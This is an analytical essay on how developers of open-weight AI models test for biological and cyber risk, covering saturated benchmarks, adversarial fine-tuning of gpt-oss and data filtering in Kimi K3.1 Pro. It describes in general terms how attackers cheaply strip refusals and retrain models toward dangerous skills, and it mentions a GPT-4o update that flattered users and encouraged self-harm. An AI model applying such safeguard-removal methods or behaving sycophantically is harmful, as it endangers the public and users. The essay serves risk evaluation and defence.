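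Under its former safety framework, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, according to Ho and Berg. An improvement equivalent to a 20-fold increase in effective compute would call for new tests under that rule. For an open-weight model, a bad result would come too late for the developer to restrict access.

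Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, found that a small amount of computing power can measurably improve a hacking agent. They gave an imagined attacker eight hours on a single H100, a chip widely used in data centres, or the equivalent. With no outside help, the attacker could raise the agent's score on a set of practice challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting score, enough to take a score of 50% to above 70%. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking is especially open to this kind of improvement because attackers have money to gain and can check automatically whether an attempt succeeded. They found that most audits of leading models ignored this possibility.

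Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* recounts that by November 2024 Big Sleep, the successor to Project Naptime, had used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unreported memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google had tested a model of the same name on toy programs in June. The company may have updated the model in between, and expert researchers ran the search, looking for variants of flaws already reported. Still, within five months a model in that line had gone from artificial exercises to a real discovery, mostly through work on the system around it.

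Developers may also stop training before a model has reached its limit. Reflection AI reported that Beam kept improving with more reinforcement learning, with "no sign of a plateau". Anyone with the weights could in principle continue the training. Few could match the original effort, which used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips over four weeks, but an attacker would need to improve only one skill.

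Developers can fairly answer that newer models usually overtake old ones. An improved copy of a 2024 model may be more dangerous than the tests suggested and still be less capable than models anyone can download in 2026. This is a good defense of a claim about marginal risk, but not of an absolute claim that a model falls below a danger threshold. The absolute claim becomes false once someone improves the model past the threshold, whatever other models can do by then.

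### Biology benchmarks

In biology, the leading models had reached high scores on most public tests by 2025, so developers could no longer point to low ones. Ho and Berg looked at the three benchmarks that AI companies used most:

- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.
- LAB-Bench covers research tasks such as planning experiments, handling genetic sequences and reading figures.
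- The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, consists of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them with images.

They found WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, with the best models scoring so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly measure further progress. Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight benchmarks in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* and found a similar pattern. The top score on the text-only part of VCT more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025.

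Ho and Berg considered a low score on such tests a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, and a high score very hard to interpret. A model that fails a written test is unlikely to be able to guide someone through a whole attack, but one that passes may still not help them enough to complete the laboratory work.

This reasoning assumes that the attacker needs the skill being tested. Ho and Berg themselves doubted this for ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench in which models look for errors deliberately inserted into published procedures. A real attacker could read the correct procedure, so a low score on ProtocolQA would be weak evidence of safety even if the testers had given the model every tool.

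The critics thought VCT was much more informative than WMDP. WMDP's questions often resembled a science quiz, perhaps because its makers had designed it for research on removing hazardous knowledge from models. VCT tests tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experienced scientists seldom write down. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style tests miss much of laboratory work, such as interpreting ambiguous results and deciding what to do next. VCT's questions are also meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet, and its recommended format requires the model to select every correct statement and no incorrect one, which makes guessing harder.

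Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. Anthropic described VCT as saturated because Claude had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg considered this a mistake because a model can beat every expert and still have plenty of room to improve.

Later scores support them. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT, the highest score SecureBio had measured on that test. The model beat every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio has since launched a public dashboard of its results, where it reports that leading models have passed the expert baselines and are still improving.

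Open-weight models have also scored above human experts on VCT. In Meta's tests for Code World Model, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% on the 101 text-only VCT questions, Llama 4 Maverick 27.3%, Qwen3-Coder 25.7% and Code World Model 23.8%, compared with 22% for the experts. The margins of error were between six and eight points, so only gpt-oss-120b was clearly above the experts. All four models scored between 78% and 87% on WMDP's biology questions. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar set of questions about especially worrying pathogens, gpt-oss-120b scored 48.1% and the experts 31%.

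Developers can still use these tests to compare models, but they can no longer cite a low score as proof that a strong open model lacks dangerous knowledge. The scores may even understate what models can do. Meta found that giving models a tool for searching scientific papers "dramatically" improved their results on LitQA, the part of LAB-Bench about published research. Refusals may also hide ability, and users of an open-weight model can remove them. Claude Opus 4 declined more than 90% of the questions in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered.

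SecureBio has responded by building tests in which models do computer work. In ABC-Bench, models with access to Python, a command line and specialist software design DNA fragments and write code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 and other leading models beat the median expert on these tasks. The tests provide the missing tools, but the larger uncertainty remains because they don't require anyone to make anything work at a laboratory bench.

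### How much testing is enough

Developers have reasonable objections to demands to test a model at its best. Each added tool takes money and engineering time, and a badly connected tool can make a model look weaker than it is. Glazunov and Brand left the Mistral models out of their results because they could not get them to work reliably in Naptime.

Testers also have no natural point at which to stop trying to raise a score. On the original version of the second set of exercises, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 60% with 20 attempts of 16 steps each. Doubling only the number of attempts raised the score to 68%, and doubling only the number of steps raised it to 76%. If a developer had to prove that no further effort could improve the score, it could never release anything.

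Meta dealt with this in its Code World Model tests by looking for a plateau. It chose a 15-minute limit because successful attempts usually finished well before then and extra time added very little. That is a sensible way to set a time limit, but a plateau shows only that more time or more attempts won't help. In Google's corrected exercises, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% with Meta's prompt whether it had ten attempts or twenty, but its score rose to 55% with tools.

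Benchmarks can also exaggerate danger. The unintended shortcut in Meta's exercises inflated scores that seemed to show skill at exploiting memory errors. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with the AI models of mid-2025 were no more likely to complete all three core tasks than novices without them. Yet o3 had already outscored 94% of the virologists who took VCT, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out.

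Developers still have no good reason to leave out tools that any competent attacker would use, because these objections only show that it is unreasonable to demand perfect testing, which few critics do. Project Naptime needed only a code browser, Python, a debugger and an answer checker, and OpenAI gave its gpt-oss models web browsing and a terminal when it tested them the following year. A developer that has tested with such ordinary tools can allow for what it has missed by requiring a wide margin between the measured score and the level that would worry it. The margin should be wider for an open-weight model, since other people will keep improving it after testing ends.

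## Fine-tuning tests before release

Adversarial fine-tuning lets a developer anticipate some of the ways other people will modify a model after release. Testers train a private copy, as an attacker might, to comply with harmful requests or to become better at a dangerous skill, and then run the safety tests on that copy. Meta reported no such test for Llama 3.1 or Code World Model, whereas OpenAI based much of its case for gpt-oss on one.

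### Testing Llama 3.1 with its refusals intact

The week after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the Center for AI Policy credited the company for testing the model voluntarily but criticized how it did so. As far as the Center could tell from Meta's technical report, the company had tested only the version trained to refuse dangerous requests, even though researchers had already stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for about $200. The Center thought this test was too easy for the results to be reassuring, and that it suited a closed-source system rather than an open-source one.

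The Center inferred from Meta's silence that Meta had not removed the model's refusals, but Meta may have done so without mentioning it. If Meta left the refusals in place, its weapons-planning trial was biased towards finding no uplift, because a team whose model declined some questions would have received less help than an attacker with a modified copy.

Later measurements suggest that this bias can be large. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models before and after removing their safeguards, at sizes from 0.5 billion parameters to 405 billion, the size of the largest model in Meta's trial. Removing the safeguards substantially increased dangerous capabilities in biochemistry and hacking, and the increase was greater in larger models. Some of it probably comes from questions that the original models could answer but refused, since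 refusals normally count as failures in a test. An attacker who removes the refusals gets those answers too.

OpenAI researchers have made much the same objection as the Center. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cite the Llama 3 paper among recent releases whose developers estimated possible harm from how often a model refused unsafe prompts. The "key flaw" they see in this method is that it covers only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. The Center was right that Meta should have tested a copy without refusals, especially as making one was so cheap, but it did not show that the test would have changed Meta's conclusion about a model from 2024.

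### Meta's assumption about Code World Model

Meta first published its safety report on Code World Model in September 2025, seven weeks after OpenAI's study appeared. Meta cited that study in the report, called fine-tuning "a valuable direction" and said it intended to explore it in future evaluations of open models. It left fine-tuning out of this evaluation because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

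Zach Stein-Perlman answered that one expert is enough, because that person can publish the altered weights for everyone else.

At least one open-weight developer has since accepted this reasoning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai, sorts potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with as much skill and computing power as a developer's own team. It warns that a more capable group can do the difficult work for ordinary users.

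Meta's assumption also fits badly with its later policy. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, collected descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. In the April 2026 version of its policy, Meta aims to "model competent, incentivized adversaries whose capabilities reflect the specific deployment context". For a model that anyone can download, that context includes experts with full access to the weights.

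Stein-Perlman also conceded that the omission might not have mattered much to the results. He thought models generally don't refuse the kind of tests Meta used, in some cases because the questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. In Meta's biology tests, refusals were indeed rare overall, and gpt-oss-120b declined only 3–4% of questions on two in-house tests. In the cybersecurity tests, some models gave general advice instead of attempting a challenge, and Meta acknowledged that a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning.

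Training a model in new skills is a separate problem, and here it helps Meta that its claim is marginal. Suppose Code World Model scores s₁ on a dangerous skill and retraining would add g₁, while the best existing open model scores s₂ and retraining would add g₂. Meta's tests support the view that s₁ is no higher than s₂. Its conclusion requires more, namely that

s₁ + g₁ ≤ s₂ + g₂

This conclusion follows if retraining would improve Code World Model no more than it would improve the competing model. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that omitting fine-tuning tests might be acceptable because people can also retrain the existing open models.

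The assumption of equal gains is plausible but untested. Code World Model has 32 billion parameters, while Qwen3-Coder, one of the models Meta compared it with, has 480 billion. Smaller models are generally cheaper to retrain, so an attacker with a fixed budget might improve Code World Model more than Qwen3-Coder. Meta therefore gave a poor reason for skipping the test, but its conclusion is still probably correct, because its model was no better than the others to begin with and a small model has less room to improve.

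### How OpenAI attacked its own model

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI repeated its view that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of changes a malicious party could make, including fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues applied this standard to gpt-oss-120b.

They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

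The imagined attacker's budget was generous and might about equal the computing cost of originally training gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reports that the original training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. Such an attacker would mainly lack OpenAI's staff, data and methods, which the researchers supplied by using the company's own system for training reasoning models.

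The researchers trained the model in two ways. Anti-refusal training rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general science questions. The researchers then trained copies of the model, each to be as capable as possible in one dangerous field. For biology, they combined specialist material with practice at using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they had the model practise on 264 hacking challenges in a simulated computer environment. They described the procedure only in general terms, to avoid guiding attackers, and did not release the altered weights.

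### The biology results

Wallace and colleagues used four biology tests to compare the fine-tuned model with human experts, OpenAI's closed model o3, and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from the public version by tricking it or by splitting a harmful question into innocent parts.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
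|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice answers on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
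| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | The error in an altered laboratory procedure that is publicly available | 54% | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | The error in a laboratory procedure that is not available online | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below | Significantly better |

A strong individual here means an expert at the 80th percentile, who outscored four-fifths of the experts tested.

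Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. The one-point lead means little, because o3 scored higher on this test too in OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the release version instead of the near-final version in the study. Zhang gives the gap as 1.2 points in o3's favour.

The Gryphon result best illustrates the Center for AI Policy's complaint. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the approximate expert baseline. A company that tested only the released version would have recorded no ability on this test. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser.

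SecureBio ran four further tests covering work with pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tested the model on design tasks and had people probe it by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but fell short of o3 in overall reliability and depth.

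### The hacking results

Fine-tuning made much less difference to hacking ability. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error. It scored three points below o3 in the model card. OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which a model had to chain several steps into a complete attack, and no model completed any of them unaided.

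Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small improvement. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. Most failures involved general weaknesses in working independently, such as misjudging time limits, using tools badly or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in this kind of work, so there may have been few easy gains left.

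The researchers tried other ways of raising the scores, including training on successful solutions from another model and having the model choose the best of several next steps. None added more than four percentage points. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, had improved their hacking agent considerably with very little computing power. A model with less prior training may improve more, so developers of other models should not take reassurance from OpenAI's result.

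Repeated attempts were more promising for an attacker. To estimate how many would be needed, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results:

share of challenges solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α accounts for a model often failing in the same way each time. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones, since 100^0.5 = 10. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges, though they called this a naive estimate.

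Whether 367 attempts is reassuring depends on the attacker. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer can fail hundreds of times without being noticed, while someone attacking a live system may set off an alarm after a few failures. Zhang argues more generally that testers cannot sensibly choose between five attempts and a hundred until they specify how much time and money the attacker has. OpenAI did specify its attacker's resources, and a seven-figure budget would pay for hundreds of attempts wherever nobody was watching.

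The tests still support OpenAI's cyber claim for August 2025 fairly well. The fine-tuned model failed on every simulated network, and OpenAI considered those networks simpler than a real company's systems. The main gap is that the training data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker who collected such examples might have used them to improve the model.

### How much depended on o3

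OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss was below its High threshold relied heavily on a comparison with o3. In biology, a model counts as High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 overall, so OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High too. This argument depends on the earlier judgement about o3 being correct.

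That judgement was a close call in biology. METR, which reviewed the fine-tuning method, described o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had scored above the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four existing biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. In July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating another model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

The finding that o3 beat the experts on three of the four tests depends on the baseline. On tacit knowledge, every model OpenAI tested for the gpt-oss card outscored a strong individual expert, but none matched the score of the experts' most common answers. METR presumably used the individual score. If it had used the higher one, o3 would have beaten the experts on only two tests.

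ProtocolQA was not an ideal test to rely on so heavily. Ho and Berg had doubted its relevance, since a real attacker could read the correct procedure. But a novice following a correct procedure will still make mistakes in the laboratory, and working out what went wrong is a skill much like the one ProtocolQA tests. OpenAI also reports that all the models scored below the median expert's 42%, well short of the 54% baseline.

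OpenAI strengthened this part of its case by adding TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that could not be found online, so a model could not have memorised them. Twelve experts with doctorates set the baseline, and again every model, including o3, fell below it. But the test had only 52 questions, so a score of about 30% has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points from the selection of questions alone. The baseline is also uncertain, because the 80th percentile of 12 people depends on the scores of two or three of them.

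Fine-tuning tests also leave some uncertainty about what a better attacker could achieve. Tse and colleagues argue that these tests give a tighter upper limit on a model's abilities than ordinary tests do. Fine-tuning brings the estimate closer to the true limit, but strictly speaking the results show only what the testers managed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and incomplete, that they gave the model only basic tools, and that further training on biology texts might add knowledge that reinforcement learning could not, including material OpenAI had filtered out.

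These gaps matter for gpt-oss in biology because the fine-tuned model came close to o3, which was close to the High threshold. They would hardly matter for a model far below it. OpenAI's absolute claim was a reasonable judgement, but the tests left it little room for error.

### The comparison with rival open models

OpenAI's claim about marginal biological risk did not depend on where it set the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model they tested, though usually by a small margin. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

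The comparison was uneven because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss and did not give the rival models the same tools. They acknowledged that this understated what an attacker could do with the rival models, and said they lacked the capacity to fine-tune them all.

This flaw makes OpenAI's conclusion more likely to hold, because fine-tuning the rivals would have raised their scores or left them unchanged, so gpt-oss's lead would have shrunk or stayed the same. The researchers also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that appears to use DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much a rival could gain from browsing.

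SecureBio's tests leave a more serious gap, because they included only one of the three open rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528. Fine-tuned gpt-oss outperformed that model, which had been the best open model available. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to test. The evidence that those two had largely caught up with gpt-oss comes from OpenAI's own follow-up tests. There is no particular reason to distrust those tests, but the outside evidence does not confirm this finding, which is the most important part of the comparison.

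Claims about marginal risk can also change quickly as other models are released. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added two other models that came out partway through the study. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a bigger step forward.

Test scores may also miss differences in who can use a model. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger. Wallace and colleagues list ease of running and fine-tuning among the factors their comparison left out. Ease of use matters little to a well-funded attacker, but gpt-oss might have helped a small group with one good machine more than the scores suggest, because the equally capable alternatives were harder to run.

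### METR's review

Outside reviewers saw the method before the release, but under tight limits. OpenAI told them that their recommendations had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, propose additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous capabilities, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. An eight-week laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues could not have met that deadline. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it, and nobody asked it to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

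METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says its conclusions did not change in the process, but OpenAI asked it to delete a reference to differences between the paper's early draft and published version, because OpenAI regards drafts as confidential. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's summary of what changed.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six and partly addressed the other. Some of the changes were substantial:

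- METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again.
- METR wanted the biology training to include material more like ProtocolQA, since performance on that test could decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI added exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures.
- METR asked OpenAI to spell out what money, skills and data its attacker would have, and to separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability. OpenAI added a description of the attacker and results for a version trained only to stop refusing.

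The partly addressed item was a request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI has not published.

METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight. The ninth is probably the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR counts as partly addressed and leaves out of the total.

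Other figures are harder to reconcile. OpenAI reports 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including 12 urgent ones. If METR made 17 of them and marked six as urgent, the other reviewers made only five, too few to account for the other six urgent ones. OpenAI probably grouped or labelled some items differently than METR did, so the recommendations it declined are more informative than the share it accepted.

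An appendix to the model card describes three urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down. One was to have the model generate several answers in every test and choose the best. OpenAI replied that it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further benefit. That expectation is reasonable given its results. Choosing among several next steps produced only minor gains in hacking, and taking the most common of several answers did not help on the tacit-knowledge test.

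Another suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it provided a unique safety signal. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have beaten the expert baseline on every test METR counted, and OpenAI would have found it harder to explain why o3 was below High. Keeping it was still defensible, because ProtocolQA measures something the other tests miss, and results from the new TroubleshootingBench were consistent with it.

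The third concerned attackers who use open and closed models together. A closed model may be more capable but refuse the most dangerous questions, so an attacker could use it for whatever it will answer and turn to an open model for the rest. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to estimate how well this combination would perform. OpenAI declined because closed models already answer nearly all of its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins, so the estimate would have revealed little about real malicious tasks. This is a fair reason not to make the estimate, but it also means that OpenAI's tests could not measure one of the main advantages an open model offers an attacker, which is help with what closed models refuse.

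### What the study established, and who has followed it

Wallace and colleagues showed that a capable team with a large budget could raise gpt-oss's scores on several biology tests and easily remove its refusals, but could do little to improve its hacking. They made a good case that the model added little to what other open models could do in biology in August 2025. Their evidence that the fine-tuned model was safely below a dangerous level is weaker, because the margin between o3 and High was narrow.

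The fine-tuning tests did not measure harm. The 2025 abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* said that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The abstract of the 2026 conference version instead ends by saying that the results led the researchers to believe that the net new harm from the release was "limited". That may be true, but concluding it from test scores requires a further inference about what people do with the model.

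The study nevertheless set a much higher standard than Meta had. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that judging the real risks of open-weight releases requires testing altered models. They contrast gpt-oss with an April 2025 update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

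Smaller developers can fairly object that they lack a seven-figure budget and OpenAI's training system, but the objection has much less force for anti-refusal training, which researchers had done on Llama 2 for $200. For the more expensive training in dangerous skills, Tse and colleagues suggest the most intensive evaluation for models that exceed the best closed ones, and simpler checks for models well below that level. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a closed one, to allow for what attackers could add. A developer that cannot afford OpenAI's test could use this lower threshold instead.

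Few of the best-known open-weight developers have published anything comparable to OpenAI's study. Meta deferred the work to future reports. Zhang found that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had mostly not even disclosed what kind of attacker they had in mind.

Z.ai has endorsed adversarial fine-tuning tests without reporting that it ran them. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026 calls these tests "a necessary step for open-weight release". It also cites GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released three months earlier, as an example of a staged release. Tse and colleagues say that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but not that anyone fine-tuned the model as an attacker would. The GLM-5.3 model card reports no such test either. The omission is significant because Z.ai advertised the model as state of the art at finding vulnerabilities.

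Moonshot emphasised the hacking material it had removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, rather than reporting how dangerous an attacker could make the finished model.

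## Claims based on removing dangerous training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. It suits open-weight models better than request screening or refusal training, which anyone with the weights can skip or undo. If filtering works, an attacker has to teach the model what was removed, which takes data, skill and money.

A developer that relies on filtering has to show that the released model lacks the dangerous ability, and that it still lacks it after people train the model further or give it the missing information. A model may learn from material that the filter missed, or work things out from related material that looked harmless. Comparing the model with a copy trained on unfiltered data is useful, but it only measures how much the filter achieved, and a model can score considerably lower than that copy and still be dangerous.

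### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot found that the model grew steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier reports that the company traced this to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage that follows the initial training and uses more selective material. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks. By 5 November 2026 anyone could download the model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

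The company measured the effect with an unpublished in-house test that used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to take control of the program, with the software's usual protections switched on. The four scores Constantin gives all match a whole number of successes out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21.

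| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, built without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Removing the data lowered the new model's score by 9.5 points. Without the removal, the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the improvement. The released model still solves nearly two and a half times as many tasks as K3.

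Percentage points may make the removal look weaker than it was, because a model that already solves most of a test has little room to improve. The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. One way to allow for the crowding near 100% is to compare odds, meaning tasks solved divided by tasks failed, on a logarithmic scale:

share of the improvement undone = ln(unfiltered odds ÷ released odds) ÷ ln(unfiltered odds ÷ K3 odds)

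The odds are 9.5 for the unfiltered build, 4.25 for the released model and 0.5 for K3, so filtering removed about 27% of the improvement over K3 on a log-odds scale. By either measure, most of the improvement remained.

If the test had only 21 tasks, removing the data changed the score by two tasks. Suppose the unfiltered build solved everything the released model solved, plus those two. If the removal made no difference, chance alone would make both tasks favor the same model half the time. At the same rate, a 42-task test would show a gap of four, and chance would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. Even in this best case, the test would have needed 63 tasks for the difference to reach conventional statistical significance. By contrast, the ten-task gap between K3 and the released model is very unlikely to be luck.

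Removing the security exercises probably reduced the model's hacking ability somewhat, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. AsiaOne also describes the comparison build as "similar", so the two models may have differed in other ways.

DeepSeek's lead of 4.7 points would likewise be a single task, and another test put the models in the opposite order. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports results from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. On the company's index of cyber ability, K3.1 Pro scored 64%, ahead of 57% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and 41% for K3. K3.1 Pro also scored 95% on a separate hacking benchmark, compared with 58% for K3.

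Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, so passing an open rival would not breach the aim. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) that K3.1 Pro matched a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three simulated networks. This is consistent with Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro remained behind the best closed models. But removing dangerous training data did not stop it from becoming, by AISI's account, the first open-weight model at that level.

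### Why the removal achieved so little

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with substantially more training after the initial stage. Moonshot limited what the model learned about security in this later training, but K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 already knew, and K3 could already solve a third of the exploitation tasks.

Hacking also overlaps heavily with skills that Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone exploiting a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, run it, interpret the errors and try again, and K3.1 Pro probably learned all of this from its general coding exercises. The filter may also have missed much of the security material. Moonshot has not published enough about the removed data for anyone to tell which explanation matters more. The overlap would be harder to fix, since a stricter filter would have to remove coding material that customers value.

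The removal also partly conflicts with Moonshot's argument that open models help defenders inspect old software. Defenders, like attackers, need to find flaws, and they often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. If the removal had worked much better, it would have reduced the benefit to defenders too.

Moonshot still deserves credit for the comparison, which Maier calls rare. He suggests asking other developers for the same figures. He also considers the effect more modest than the company's presentation implies, and the figures support him. Readers need both the 81.0% and the 9.5-point drop to see how capable the model remained and how little the filter did.

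Moonshot has reported no test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost ability, and no outside group appears to have published one. Fully undoing the removal would return the model to the unfiltered build's level of about 90%, only 9.5 points above what anyone can already download. A fine-tuning test would therefore probably not change the overall assessment of the model's danger much, unless extra training took the model well beyond the unfiltered build. It would still show whether the removal is any obstacle to a competent attacker.

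OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss cannot fill the gap. Wallace and colleagues improved that model's hacking only slightly, but a model whose developer deliberately left security exercises out of its training data may improve more if it is later trained on them.

### Filtering biology from the start

In biology, a dangerous ability depends more on specific knowledge, so filtering might work better. OpenAI found that halving some of the biology data for gpt-oss made no visible difference to the model's scores. This is only weak evidence against filtering, because if a developer removes half of the hundred documents that state a fact, the model may learn it just as well from the other fifty. The result does show that developers have to measure the effect of removing data instead of assuming there is one.

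In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the material altogether. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, so differences between the models should mostly reflect the filter.

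The filter used a list of terms taken from documents on hazardous biology. The strongest version discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the initial training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small AI classifier to let harmless documents back into the final stage, which cut the removals there to about 5%. The researchers preferred to discard too much rather than too little. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model, so expense is a weak reason not to do it.

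The filtered models did poorly on questions about hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, the researchers also trained the models on text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, whereas attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards in several hundred steps or fewer.

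This is the best evidence for filtering, and the comparison with an unfiltered model makes it more convincing. But O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that Ho and Berg thought resembled a science quiz. The experiment shows that a filter can keep the facts tested by such questions out of a model, but it provides much less evidence about whether a filter can prevent a model from helping someone who is stuck on a problem in the laboratory.

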